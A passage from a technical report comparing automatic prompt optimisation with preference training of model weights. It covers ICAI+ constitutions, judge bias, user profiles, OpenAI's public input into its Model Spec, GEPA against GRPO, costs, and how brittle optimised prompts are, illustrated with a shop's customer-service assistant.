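The wording of a single principle can also fail to settle which reply is better. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% of the time, while the same model agreed with itself 81% of the time when it repeated the task. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from randomness within each model, but different models also seem to interpret the text differently. For example, one of the constitutions included "Use more specific and professional language", which can be interpreted in many ways.

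Different models can find different explanations for the same choices. On PRISM, a constitution generated by DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of new choices, and one generated by GPT-4o mini reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles were largely about understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included giving practical advice and inviting the user to say more. These scores don't show that either list is the true account of what people wanted.

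### Tuning a judge's instructions

A constitution made of principles like "prefer the shorter reply" is already a set of instructions for a judge. The shop can improve these instructions much as it would a task prompt, except that the goal is for the judge to agree with people's verdicts. It runs the judge on pairs that an employee has labelled, looks at the disagreements, edits the instructions and keeps the edit if agreement rises on other labelled pairs. PLHF tuned its evaluator's prompt this way, using experts' ratings.

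Clifford's team built a method of this kind, ICAI+, which edits one principle at a time. It tests each principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and discards those that apply too rarely or, in most runs, have an accuracy below 55%. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a model reads examples where it succeeded and failed, then rewrites it. The new versions often contain exceptions. For example, one favours replies that follow numerical limits precisely, unless this makes them inaccurate or leaves out something important.

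| Average over 18 combinations of model and dataset | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge matches the person's choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches the person's choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Model judge and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The judge's gain is well within the margin of error of about two points. The majority vote improved more, probably because the ICAI+ principles generalised better. With the original principles, the majority vote matched 69.5% of the choices used to select those principles but only 60.7% of new choices. With ICAI+, agreement fell less, from 70.2% to 64.6%.

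Some of the original principles fitted the selection data almost by accident. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. Their average accuracy was 88% on those pairs and 59% on new ones. ICAI+ reduces this problem but can't eliminate it with only 100 pairs. If a principle that is no better than chance applies to ten of them, it will get at least six right 38% of the time and so clear a 55% threshold on the final count.

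The exceptions help because they put part of the missing rule into the text. A majority vote over ICAI+ principles was nearly as accurate as the model judge, and the shop can check a vote count line by line. But the exceptions did little to make different models apply the principles the same way. Agreement between models on which reply a principle favours was 73%, compared with 72% for the original principles.

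OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) applied a similar loop to a much longer text, the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A reasoning model ranked replies according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared these rankings with people's. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Another model proposed changes to the Spec based on the disagreements, and OpenAI then used the ranker to test which changes brought its rankings closer to people's.

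The remaining 20% may arise because the Spec asks for something people don't want, because the ranker misread it, or because people disagree with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that the result depends on which model does the ranking. It also notes that its ranker had been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect the ranker's training rather than the Spec's text.

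#### How errors in the instructions spread

A wrong sentence in the judge's instructions can cause more mistakes than an employee who labels one pair wrongly, because it can affect every pair it applies to.

Suppose the instructions tell the judge to prefer the longer reply when two replies are close in quality, and this rule decides the winner for 20% of messages. Drafts A and B are equally good, but draft B's replies are always longer. Draft B wins half of the other 80% and all of the 20%, so its win rate is 60%. After 100 comparisons this looks like a real lead, and the shop keeps draft B.

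The mistake then affects every model that uses these verdicts. The optimiser model writes variants of draft B, some of which produce even longer replies. A score model learns that prompts asking for detail tend to win, and a rewriter trained on the same verdicts learns to add requests for detail to customers' messages. Each of these models may fit its training data very well.

Checking the judge against the employee's labels may not reveal the problem. Picking the longer reply matched 57% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena when length was relevant, so a rule about length can raise agreement with people while distorting the choice of prompts. A tuned judge can also fail on replies unlike those in its labelled set. A more direct test is to measure how often the judge agrees with the employee on pairs where the employee preferred the shorter reply.

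Correcting the instructions takes a minute, but it doesn't fix the earlier results. The shop would have to judge the important comparisons again, then retrain any score model or rewriter that learned from the old verdicts.

### Profiles of individual users

A shared constitution averages over people who may want different things. A user profile describes one person's preferences in writing, and the system adds it to the prompt when working for that person.

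Gao and colleagues' PRELUDE framework (2024) infers users' hidden preferences from their edits to a model's output. Edits are a promising source of feedback because users make them anyway. Henneking and Beger describe PRELUDE as a way to adapt a model without the cost of fine-tuning.

In the shop, the assistant might draft "We're so sorry for the terrible inconvenience this has caused you", and an employee might cut it to "Sorry about the lamp" and move the order number to the first line. A model could compare the two versions and write "Keeps apologies short. Puts the order number first." The assistant would use both lines in its next draft, and if they describe her preferences correctly, she would have less to change.

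A single edit can have several explanations, though. She may dislike all long apologies, or only this one because the customer sounded cheerful. If the profile records a general dislike, the assistant will be too brief with a customer whose wedding present arrived broken. Recording the kind of message along with the preference makes this less likely, but the system then needs more edits to cover each kind. She may also correct a fact, such as a wrong postage price, which isn't evidence about her style.

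Choices between replies can produce a user profile too. Findeis and colleagues wrote "personal constitutions" of three principles each for two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution helped a model judge reproduce that user's choices but didn't transfer well to the other user's. The researchers picked these two users because their preferences differed, so the contrast would be smaller for a typical pair.

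The test used the same choices that had produced the constitutions, which makes success much easier. A principle that favours replies at random will match at least eight of nine choices about 2% of the time. If a model proposes 50 irrelevant principles, at least one will probably seem to describe the user very well.

A convincing test needs choices that weren't used to build the profile, and more of them than most people make. Suppose a standard judge predicts 65% of a user's choices, a judge with her profile predicts 75%, and the two give different answers on 30% of pairs. The shop would need about 115 new choices from that user for the improvement to reach two standard errors. It could pool choices from a group of users, but that would show only whether profiles help on average, not whether any particular profile is right.

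Profiles can also describe groups. Findeis and colleagues studied two groups in PRISM, each made up of people born in the same region, whose views of particular models differed from the average. The constitution for one group, based on 30 pairs, mostly favoured concise replies, while those for the other, based on 80, often favoured more detail. Each worked better for its own group. But they warn that several explanations may fit the same choices, and that someone could select the one that supports a prejudice. Nobody can correct such a profile on behalf of everyone born in a region, as a person can correct a line in her own.

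### Public input into OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 project applied the same idea to its public Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each person 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, the participant ranked four replies and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants didn't read or comment on the whole Spec.

Proposed edits came from the automated loop described above and from a researcher, who read the participants' responses and drafted changes. A model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported the researcher's changes. The loop could handle far more responses, but OpenAI found that the researcher could make inferences the loop missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

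OpenAI, not the participants, chose the final edits. Its staff revised the proposals and took them through internal review, which weighed people's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual rankings can't show. For example, a person ranking one reply about an election isn't considering what would happen if a campaign generated a million of them. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

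One adopted change concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", which left it unclear whether "general" described the subject or the audience. The new text allows content for an unspecified or broad audience, whatever topic, politician or party it concerns. Both versions prohibit exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate people.

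According to OwnYourAI, many participants favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected the proposal because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a change to allow erotica for consenting adults, saying that this needed more research and safeguards. So public preferences affected the text, but the company kept the final decision.

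The revised Spec came out on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several improvements in that version to the collective alignment process. Other changes, such as new rules for agents, had different origins. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

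Unlike an edit to the shop's system prompt, an edit to the Spec doesn't change a model's behaviour immediately. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people and uses it as a target for training and evaluation. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. Training may lag behind the latest text, teach a model something that contradicts the Spec, or fail to cover an unusual case. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, to find where a model's behaviour differs from the Spec.

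## What prompts can change compared with weights

Training and prompting differ in the behaviour they can produce, as well as in how quickly an edit takes effect.

Preference training with a KL penalty ideally reweights the model's old probabilities by reward, the solution that Trivedi and colleagues quote:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

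Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A prompt search can only choose among the fixed model's distributions $M(\cdot\mid p,x)$. If no prompt makes the model behave a certain way, the search can't produce that behaviour, however much feedback it gets.

Suppose the shop's model gives three kinds of reply to the message about the cracked lamp. Draft B asks for steps, and a new draft also tells the assistant to ask for a photo.

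| Reply | Reward | No prompt | Ideal result of training, $\beta=1$ | Draft B | New draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only links to the policy | 0 | 70% | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| Lists the steps | 1 | 25% | 29% | 85% | 8% |
| Lists the steps and asks for a photo | 3 | 5% | 42% | 5% | 90% |

The average reward is 1.5 after training, 1.0 with draft B and 2.8 with the new draft. The new draft earns more here because the penalty keeps the trained model close to its old behaviour. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained model would ask for a photo 89% of the time, about as often as with the new draft.

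Prompts have a further advantage when the desired behaviour is rare. Reinforcement learning can only reward an output after the model has produced it, so it may never reinforce a behaviour that appears once in a million replies. A prompt that describes the behaviour may immediately make it common.

Training works better than prompting when even the best prompt leaves some bad replies. Suppose 2% of replies still promise an unconfirmed delivery date, although the prompt forbids it. If training starts from that behaviour and rewards those replies $5\beta$ less than the others, their share should ideally fall to about 0.014%. Real training only approximates this, but adding more wording to the prompt may not reduce the 2% at all.

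### What a prompt can supply

Style and format are the easiest things to change with a prompt. A leading model's training data already includes many short apologies and numbered lists, so the prompt only has to specify which one the shop wants.

Task rules are also easy to state in a prompt. A model can't predict that a particular shop refunds anything under £30 without asking for the item back, but one sentence can supply that rule. The model must still be able to apply the rules it is given, and a long list with exceptions may need more careful reasoning than it can manage.

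Missing skills are harder to add. If the target model can barely write Welsh, telling it to write fluent Welsh won't help much. A prompt can sometimes bring out a skill that the model uses inconsistently, as OPRO's prompts did with school mathematics. Preference training is also poor at creating new skills, because it mainly changes how often the model produces outputs it can already produce. The shop would probably need a model trained on much more Welsh text.

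A prompt can supply missing knowledge, but only as much as fits. If a shop sells 5,000 products and describes each in 40 tokens, the full catalogue takes 200,000 tokens, which the model would have to process with every message. Looking up the relevant product and inserting only its description takes less computation. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a model can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that the total amount of new information has an upper limit however long the prompt is.

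### Theoretical limits

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prompts made of ordinary tokens. They prove that, for some sets of questions, no single transformer (the standard design for language models) can reach a given accuracy on every possible set of answers through prompting alone. This holds even if the prompt's length can grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. In the proof, they construct two questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so it can't answer both well.

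Another of their results is that most 1,000-token answers can't have a 100-token prompt that reliably produces them, because there are far more answers than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ such prompts but $50{,}000^{1000}$ such answers. This matters little to the shop, which would accept any of many good replies.

Yu and colleagues also find that a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer continues. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least with some transformers.

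The result about short prompts is less discouraging than it sounds, because a prompt can determine the language of a long answer even though its average effect per token is tiny. An instruction to reply in French mostly affects the first few words. After that, the French already written makes more French likely, with or without the instruction. The result about long prompts holds only above a length that depends on the model and may be far greater than that of any prompt in use.

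Finding the best prompt is also hard. Yu's team prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the prompt has to work for only one question, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and the shop needs a good prompt rather than the best one.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) gives a more favourable result, proving that a single fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. But the proof shows only that such a transformer exists, and it needn't resemble a model that the shop could rent.

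Even soft prompts, which feed a model trainable numbers in place of text, have limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn certain small datasets with any soft prompt, and presents this as a basic disadvantage compared with changing the weights.

### Why text may need fewer examples

A search can find a prompt that works on the training examples by luck and fails on new ones. There are fewer short prompts than settings of a model's weights, so a search over short prompts has fewer chances to succeed by luck. A standard bound quantifies this effect.

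Let $\mathrm{err}(p)$ be the share of future messages on which prompt $p$ fails, and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(p)$ the share of $n$ training messages on which it fails. For one prompt chosen in advance, the probability that the first exceeds the second by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ prompts of length $L$. Adding this probability over all of them and setting the total to $\delta$ gives a bound that holds for every such prompt at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

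$$\mathrm{err}(p)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(p)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{L\ln V+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, 1,000 training messages and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1082+3}{2000}}\approx 0.74 .$$

A prompt with no failures in training could therefore fail on up to 74% of new messages, which makes the guarantee useless.

Most of the $V^L$ prompts are gibberish that no search would return. A better version of the bound replaces $L\ln V$ with $-\ln P(p)$, where $P(p)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt before it is given any training messages. If this is 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, a typical probability of about 14% each, the term for the 100-token prompt is 200 instead of 1,082. The gap falls to 0.32, which is still too large to be much help. For a 20-token prompt it is 0.15.

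The bound becomes useful when the shop chooses from a pool of drafts it wrote beforehand. With 20 drafts, $\ln 20\approx 3$ replaces the first term, and the gap is only 0.055. This calculation doesn't apply if an optimiser model wrote the drafts after reading the same messages, because other messages would have led to other drafts. Testing the finished drafts on new messages solves this problem.

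All these versions assume that the training messages are independent draws from the same source as future ones, that the target model doesn't change, and that the measure of failure is correct. With preference data, a failure could mean losing a comparison with a fixed reference prompt. The bound would then limit unexpected losses in the judge's future verdicts, but it wouldn't show that the verdicts are right.

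Yu and colleagues derive a similar bound with larger constants. With the same numbers it gives 2.98, which is uninformative because an error gap can't exceed 1. They also show that overfitting can be severe. For a particular transformer and source of data, with 1,000 examples and a prompt of about 460 tokens, there will almost always be some prompt that does at least 95 percentage points better or worse on the examples than on new data. They built this transformer for the proof, so ordinary models may be much less prone to this, but limiting a prompt to a few hundred tokens doesn't by itself guarantee that it won't overfit.

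Counting possible weights gives an even worse bound on the gap, about 6,700 for a model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. Trained networks generalise far better than such bounds imply, so comparing two useless bounds doesn't prove that prompts need fewer examples.

The optimiser model already has a lot of knowledge about the task before it is given any examples, so if one critique shows that customers want to know what to do first, it can write a rule that applies to every message. Reinforcement learning uses only a number for each reply, so it has to find the same rule by trial and error.

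### BPO against PPO and DPO

Of the main direct comparisons, only *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) used preference data to train both the weights and the prompt rewriter. It compared its rewriter, BPO, with PPO and DPO on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the figures below are wins minus losses in percentage points.

| Comparison | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
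|---|---|---|
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| PPO with BPO against PPO alone | +14.8 | +12.3 |
| DPO with BPO against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |

The paper claims that BPO outperforms both methods, but the standard error is about four points, so BPO and DPO are tied. With Claude v1.3 as the second judge, BPO also led DPO by only 1.2 and 1.4 points. The last two rows are more informative because they show that a rewriter improved models that had already been through preference training, so its gains didn't simply duplicate those from training.

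BPO's win over PPO may partly reflect a weak baseline. Cheng and colleagues ran PPO for one pass over 16,000 examples, and their description of the training settings omits DPO. BPO also learned from rewrites written by ChatGPT, so a fairer test would give the weight-trained models answers or critiques from ChatGPT too.

### GEPA against GRPO

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt search with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Savolainen's team used for their rewriter. The signal was accuracy on labelled examples or another task score, along with written feedback, so the results don't show how well either method would work with preferences.

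GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and improves one at a time. It runs the chosen prompt on a few training examples and collects the outputs, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model uses these to revise the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a validation set.

To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA finds the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation example. It removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every example, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore remain a candidate if it handles one kind of message unusually well. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised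 the prompt with the best average.

The table shows the main results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
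| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts compares GRPO's full budget with the number of rollouts GEPA had used when it found its best prompt. GEPA's full budget was 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

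The pattern fits the distinction between missing rules and missing skills. The HotpotQA system searches for documents, summarises them and then searches again. Its starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query based on the question and the summary. GEPA's prompt specified that the query should target documents the first search had missed. A rule like that is easy to write down but slow to learn from scores. Competition mathematics depends more on skill, and GRPO did better on AIME-2025, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so a six-point difference is weak evidence.

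There is good reason to doubt that GRPO performed as well as it could. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so its settings may not have suited the tasks. Agrawal and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and so might have limited GRPO. They report a similar result when they trained all the weights, which addresses the concern about LoRA, but poor settings could still have held GRPO back.

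GEPA also received more information from each rollout. Its model read explanations of what went wrong, while GRPO learned from numbers, so GEPA's success may be due more to written feedback than to changing prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a result like this can reflect what a method can express, how efficiently it searches or how informative its feedback is. It also cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive overall, but GRPO did better on some tasks.

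GEPA is efficient, but it still needs enough calls to improve a prompt reliably. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with a budget of 250 calls. With 1,000 calls, this happened in only 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

### When an expert judges open-ended work

Prompt search did much worse in a study of tasks without right answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert. It critiqued each output and scored it from 0 to 100, rather than comparing outputs.

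They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using up to roughly 100,000 judged outputs. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured other methods by the share of these gains that each one recovered.

| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
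| Prompt search in the style of GEPA | 0% | 25% |
| Weight training, graded by the untrained model | 8% | 39% |
| Weight training, graded with a rubric based on the expert's critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weight training, graded by a model fine-tuned on the expert's critiques | 80% to 100% | 100% |

The prompt search had hundreds to thousands of expert judgements. The rubric method for stories used about 3,000, and the fine-tuned graders needed several thousand or more. More judgements might have helped the prompt search, but for stories, the lighter fine-tuning runs recovered 80% with perhaps two or three times as many judgements as the rubric method. Ye and Benton conclude that reaching the highest performance requires changing the weights.

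That conclusion is plausible for stories, because a small model may recognise good prose and still write badly. However, the paper describes the prompt search only briefly, so it's hard to tell how well it was tuned. Each method was run once or twice, and no human expert took part. Haiku 4.5 improved and Qwen3-8B did not, which suggests that a more capable model may respond better to written advice, although the two models had different tasks.

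The third and fourth rows compare rewriting the grader's rubric with fine-tuning its weights. Rewriting the rubric helped at first, but later revisions added little, while fine-tuning kept the grader in agreement with the expert for much longer. Written feedback mattered here too, since a grader trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each update.

### Running costs

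A long prompt adds to the cost of every call. Suppose the shop's prompt has 1,000 tokens, the provider charges \$1 per million input tokens, and the shop gets 50,000 messages a month. The prompt then costs \$50 a month. A \$2,000 training run that made the prompt unnecessary would take more than three years to pay for itself. With 5 million messages a month, it would take less than two weeks.

This calculation leaves out some training costs. The shop would need training data, people who can run the training, and often its own hosting for the new model. A prompt search doesn't require training specialists or the shop's own hosting, but it does need example messages, and the shop has to pay for the target model's outputs and the judge's verdicts.

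Changes to prompts are also easier to undo. If draft C makes the model offer refunds that the shop doesn't give, an employee can restore draft B in a minute. A company that trains weights can also keep the old version, but it usually can't remove one bad behaviour and keep the other changes. Several departments can also use the same model with different prompts, while separately trained models each need storage and testing.

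A shop that uses a closed model may be able to change only the prompt. GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, and Agrawal and colleagues had no GRPO result for that model to compare it with. Some providers offer limited training of their closed models, but they decide which methods are available.

### Combining prompts and training

The simplest combination, as in the BPO results, is to train the weights first and improve the prompts afterwards. Other methods use prompts during training. For example, *P^2O* (2026) applies GEPA to the training examples that are hard for the model.

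GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so if they all fail, the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 8%. If a better prompt raises the success rate to 30%, that chance becomes 94%, and training can reinforce the successful attempts.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) also combines GEPA and GRPO. Each round of prompt search starts from the prompts the previous round produced. In its main setup, a training step took about 100 seconds, compared with 60 for reinforcement learning alone, so the prompts have to cut the number of training steps by more than about 40% to save time.

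A team can also distil a prompt into the weights, which means training the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. If $p$ is the prompt and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(\cdot\mid p,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

With an open model, the shop could run draft B on 5,000 stored messages, save the replies, and train the model to produce those replies from the messages alone. Future calls would then need fewer tokens. This distillation by itself only copies the behaviour the prompt produced, including mistakes, but preference training can continue from the distilled model.

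Ye and Benton used a version of this to train their story grader. They gave the small model a story and the expert's critique and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, since the grader wouldn't have one later, and trained the model to write the rest from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the possible gain, as much as training on the expert's text with the same amount of data. The method worked equally well when the small model saw only the expert's written feedback and not the score.

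Improved prompts can also produce better training data. Cheng and colleagues used BPO to rewrite the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public training set, and collected new responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the new data beat one trained on the original data, with wins exceeding losses by 54 points. A model trained on only 1,000 of the new examples still led by 37 points. Because these models learned from another model's responses, the gain includes any contribution from text-davinci-003. GPT-4's judgments may also have been biased towards longer replies.

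Distillation makes most sense for behaviour that rarely changes. The shop could train the model to give the next step first, while keeping the returns deadline in the prompt. When the deadline changes from 30 days to 14, an employee only has to edit one line instead of retraining the model.

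## Readability, length and transfer of optimised prompts

A person who can read a prompt may still be unable to predict how a model will respond to it, although text seems easier to inspect and correct than weights. A prompt that works with one model may also fail with the model that replaces it.

### How readable optimised prompts are

One request in IFEval-Hard asks for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with "Is there anything else I can help with?" as its last line. Singhal and colleagues show three optimised versions of this prompt that passed every test run. PrefPO produced one of 350 characters, and one of 302 when the optimiser model was told to make minimal changes. TextGrad's version has 4,002 characters. It bans apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, and ends with a checklist that includes fragments of program code. Each sentence makes sense on its own,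 but a reader could easily miss that a rule meant to protect the last line also bans contractions from the whole poem.

The table gives averages for all 148 requests. Repetition is the share of three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. GPT-4.1 rated quality from 0 to 6, with up to two points each for readability, appropriate level of detail and ease of maintenance.

| Prompt | Length compared with original | Increase in repetition | Quality |
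|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 5.50 |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 2.2 | 0.012 | 5.26 |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 0.044 | 5.16 |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 0.117 | 2.76 |

The length and repetition figures cover every prompt in each final pool, including those a user would discard. The original prompts had the highest quality rating, so on this measure optimisation made prompts worse to work with, though only slightly under PrefPO. Under the rating instructions, "do not" clauses and self-checks lower a prompt's score. TextGrad adds many of both, so its low score is partly the result of treating them as faults, which some readers may dispute.

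Sixteen employees of Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, also rated prompts for ten of the requests without knowing which method had written them. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 and TextGrad's 2.60. The employees didn't rate the original prompts. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The human ratings support PrefPO's lead over TextGrad but are weak evidence about any individual prompt.

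On the BIG-bench Hard tasks, TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters, and repetition in MIPROv2's prompts reached 34%. Some of that repetition may be harmless, because MIPROv2 adds worked examples that share a layout.

### Why prompts grow

A critique usually describes a fault in an output, and the simplest fix is to add a rule. If a reply apologises three times, the optimiser model might add "Apologise at most once", and the new prompt will probably win its next comparison. Deleting a useless rule leaves the replies about the same, so the shorter prompt wins only about half the time. Rules therefore accumulate unless the search penalises prompt length.

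Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons why PrefPO's prompts grow less than TextGrad's. Comparisons may encourage more cautious edits, and PrefPO rewrites the losing prompt in each pair instead of revising one prompt repeatedly.

A rough count of edits supports the second reason. TextGrad revises the same prompt 15 times, so the prompts in a run, including the original, have been through an average of 7.5 edits. The average in PrefPO's final pool is only about two, assuming each rewrite is equally likely to start from any prompt in the pool. Dividing the growth in length by these averages gives about 1.8 original lengths per edit for TextGrad and 1.9 for PrefPO. On this estimate, a PrefPO edit adds about as much text as a TextGrad edit, but PrefPO's prompts go through fewer successive edits.

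Prompts can keep growing after the extra text has stopped helping. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), the largest gain on HotpotQA came early, and the prompt kept getting longer while its score stayed about the same.

How much a prompt grows also depends on the starting point. *Textual User Taste* (2026) used automatic optimisation to produce a prompt for writing profiles of users' tastes. The prompt was about 2,000 tokens long, a third of the length of the best hand-written one.

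### Keeping prompts short

The most direct remedy is to limit the prompt's length during the search. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) treats this as the usual objective with a cap on length. Once the prompt reaches the cap, adding a rule requires removing or shortening an old one.

*ESPO* (2026) tested GEPA with a limit of 1.2 times the starting prompt's length and an instruction to write compactly. This made the prompts 38% shorter and changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This was a single run, but it suggests that much of the extra text wasn't needed. The paper's own optimiser, which also proposes versions that merge or remove instructions, produced even shorter prompts and raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.7%.

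Asking for minimal edits is easier, but it can block useful changes. With this instruction, PrefPO produced prompts about half as long but solved fewer requests.

A removal test shortens a finished prompt by deleting one part at a time and keeping each deletion that doesn't make the outputs worse. The result depends heavily on the test messages. Suppose one of the shop's rules concerns wedding presents and matters for 1% of messages. A random sample of 100 messages has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the test would then delete the rule. The shop can avoid this by saving the message that led to each rule and including it in the test.

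In *Textual User Taste*, automatically removing the less informative half of a prompt's instructions preserved the profiles' accuracy, but stronger compression substantially reduced it.

### Readable text with unexpected effects

Early optimisers found some unexpectedly effective prompts. OPRO's "Take a deep breath" is ordinary English, but Singhal and colleagues note that another early method, RLPrompt, produced ungrammatical prompts that worked. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) described prompts that people generally couldn't understand but that had much the same effect as normal ones. Researchers optimised 100 of them on the open model Vicuna and ran them on other models. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 gave the top rating to more than half of them for answering the original request.

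Small formatting changes can also have large effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points when the prompt included worked examples, though this is an extreme result from an old model.

More recent measurements show smaller effects. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

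| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models were much less sensitive than Llama 3.1-8B to stray characters, but typos affected every model. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only a little. Across three kinds of word-level change, it lost an average of 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without. Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models and may be less sensitive to such changes. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions rather than a system prompt, so the figures are indirect evidence about optimised instructions.

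Some of these effects may have little to do with understanding. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models with five ways of requesting an output format. Much of the difference in accuracy came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. A model can solve the problem and still get no credit because it put the answer in the wrong place.

The shop therefore needs to test an optimised prompt again after tidying it. Rewording it might make no difference with one model and lower the score by several points with another, and reading the two versions won't show which will happen.

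### Moving a prompt to another model

A transfer test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the target model. Singhal and colleagues replaced the judge and optimiser models but kept GPT-4o as the target, so their tests don't measure transfer.

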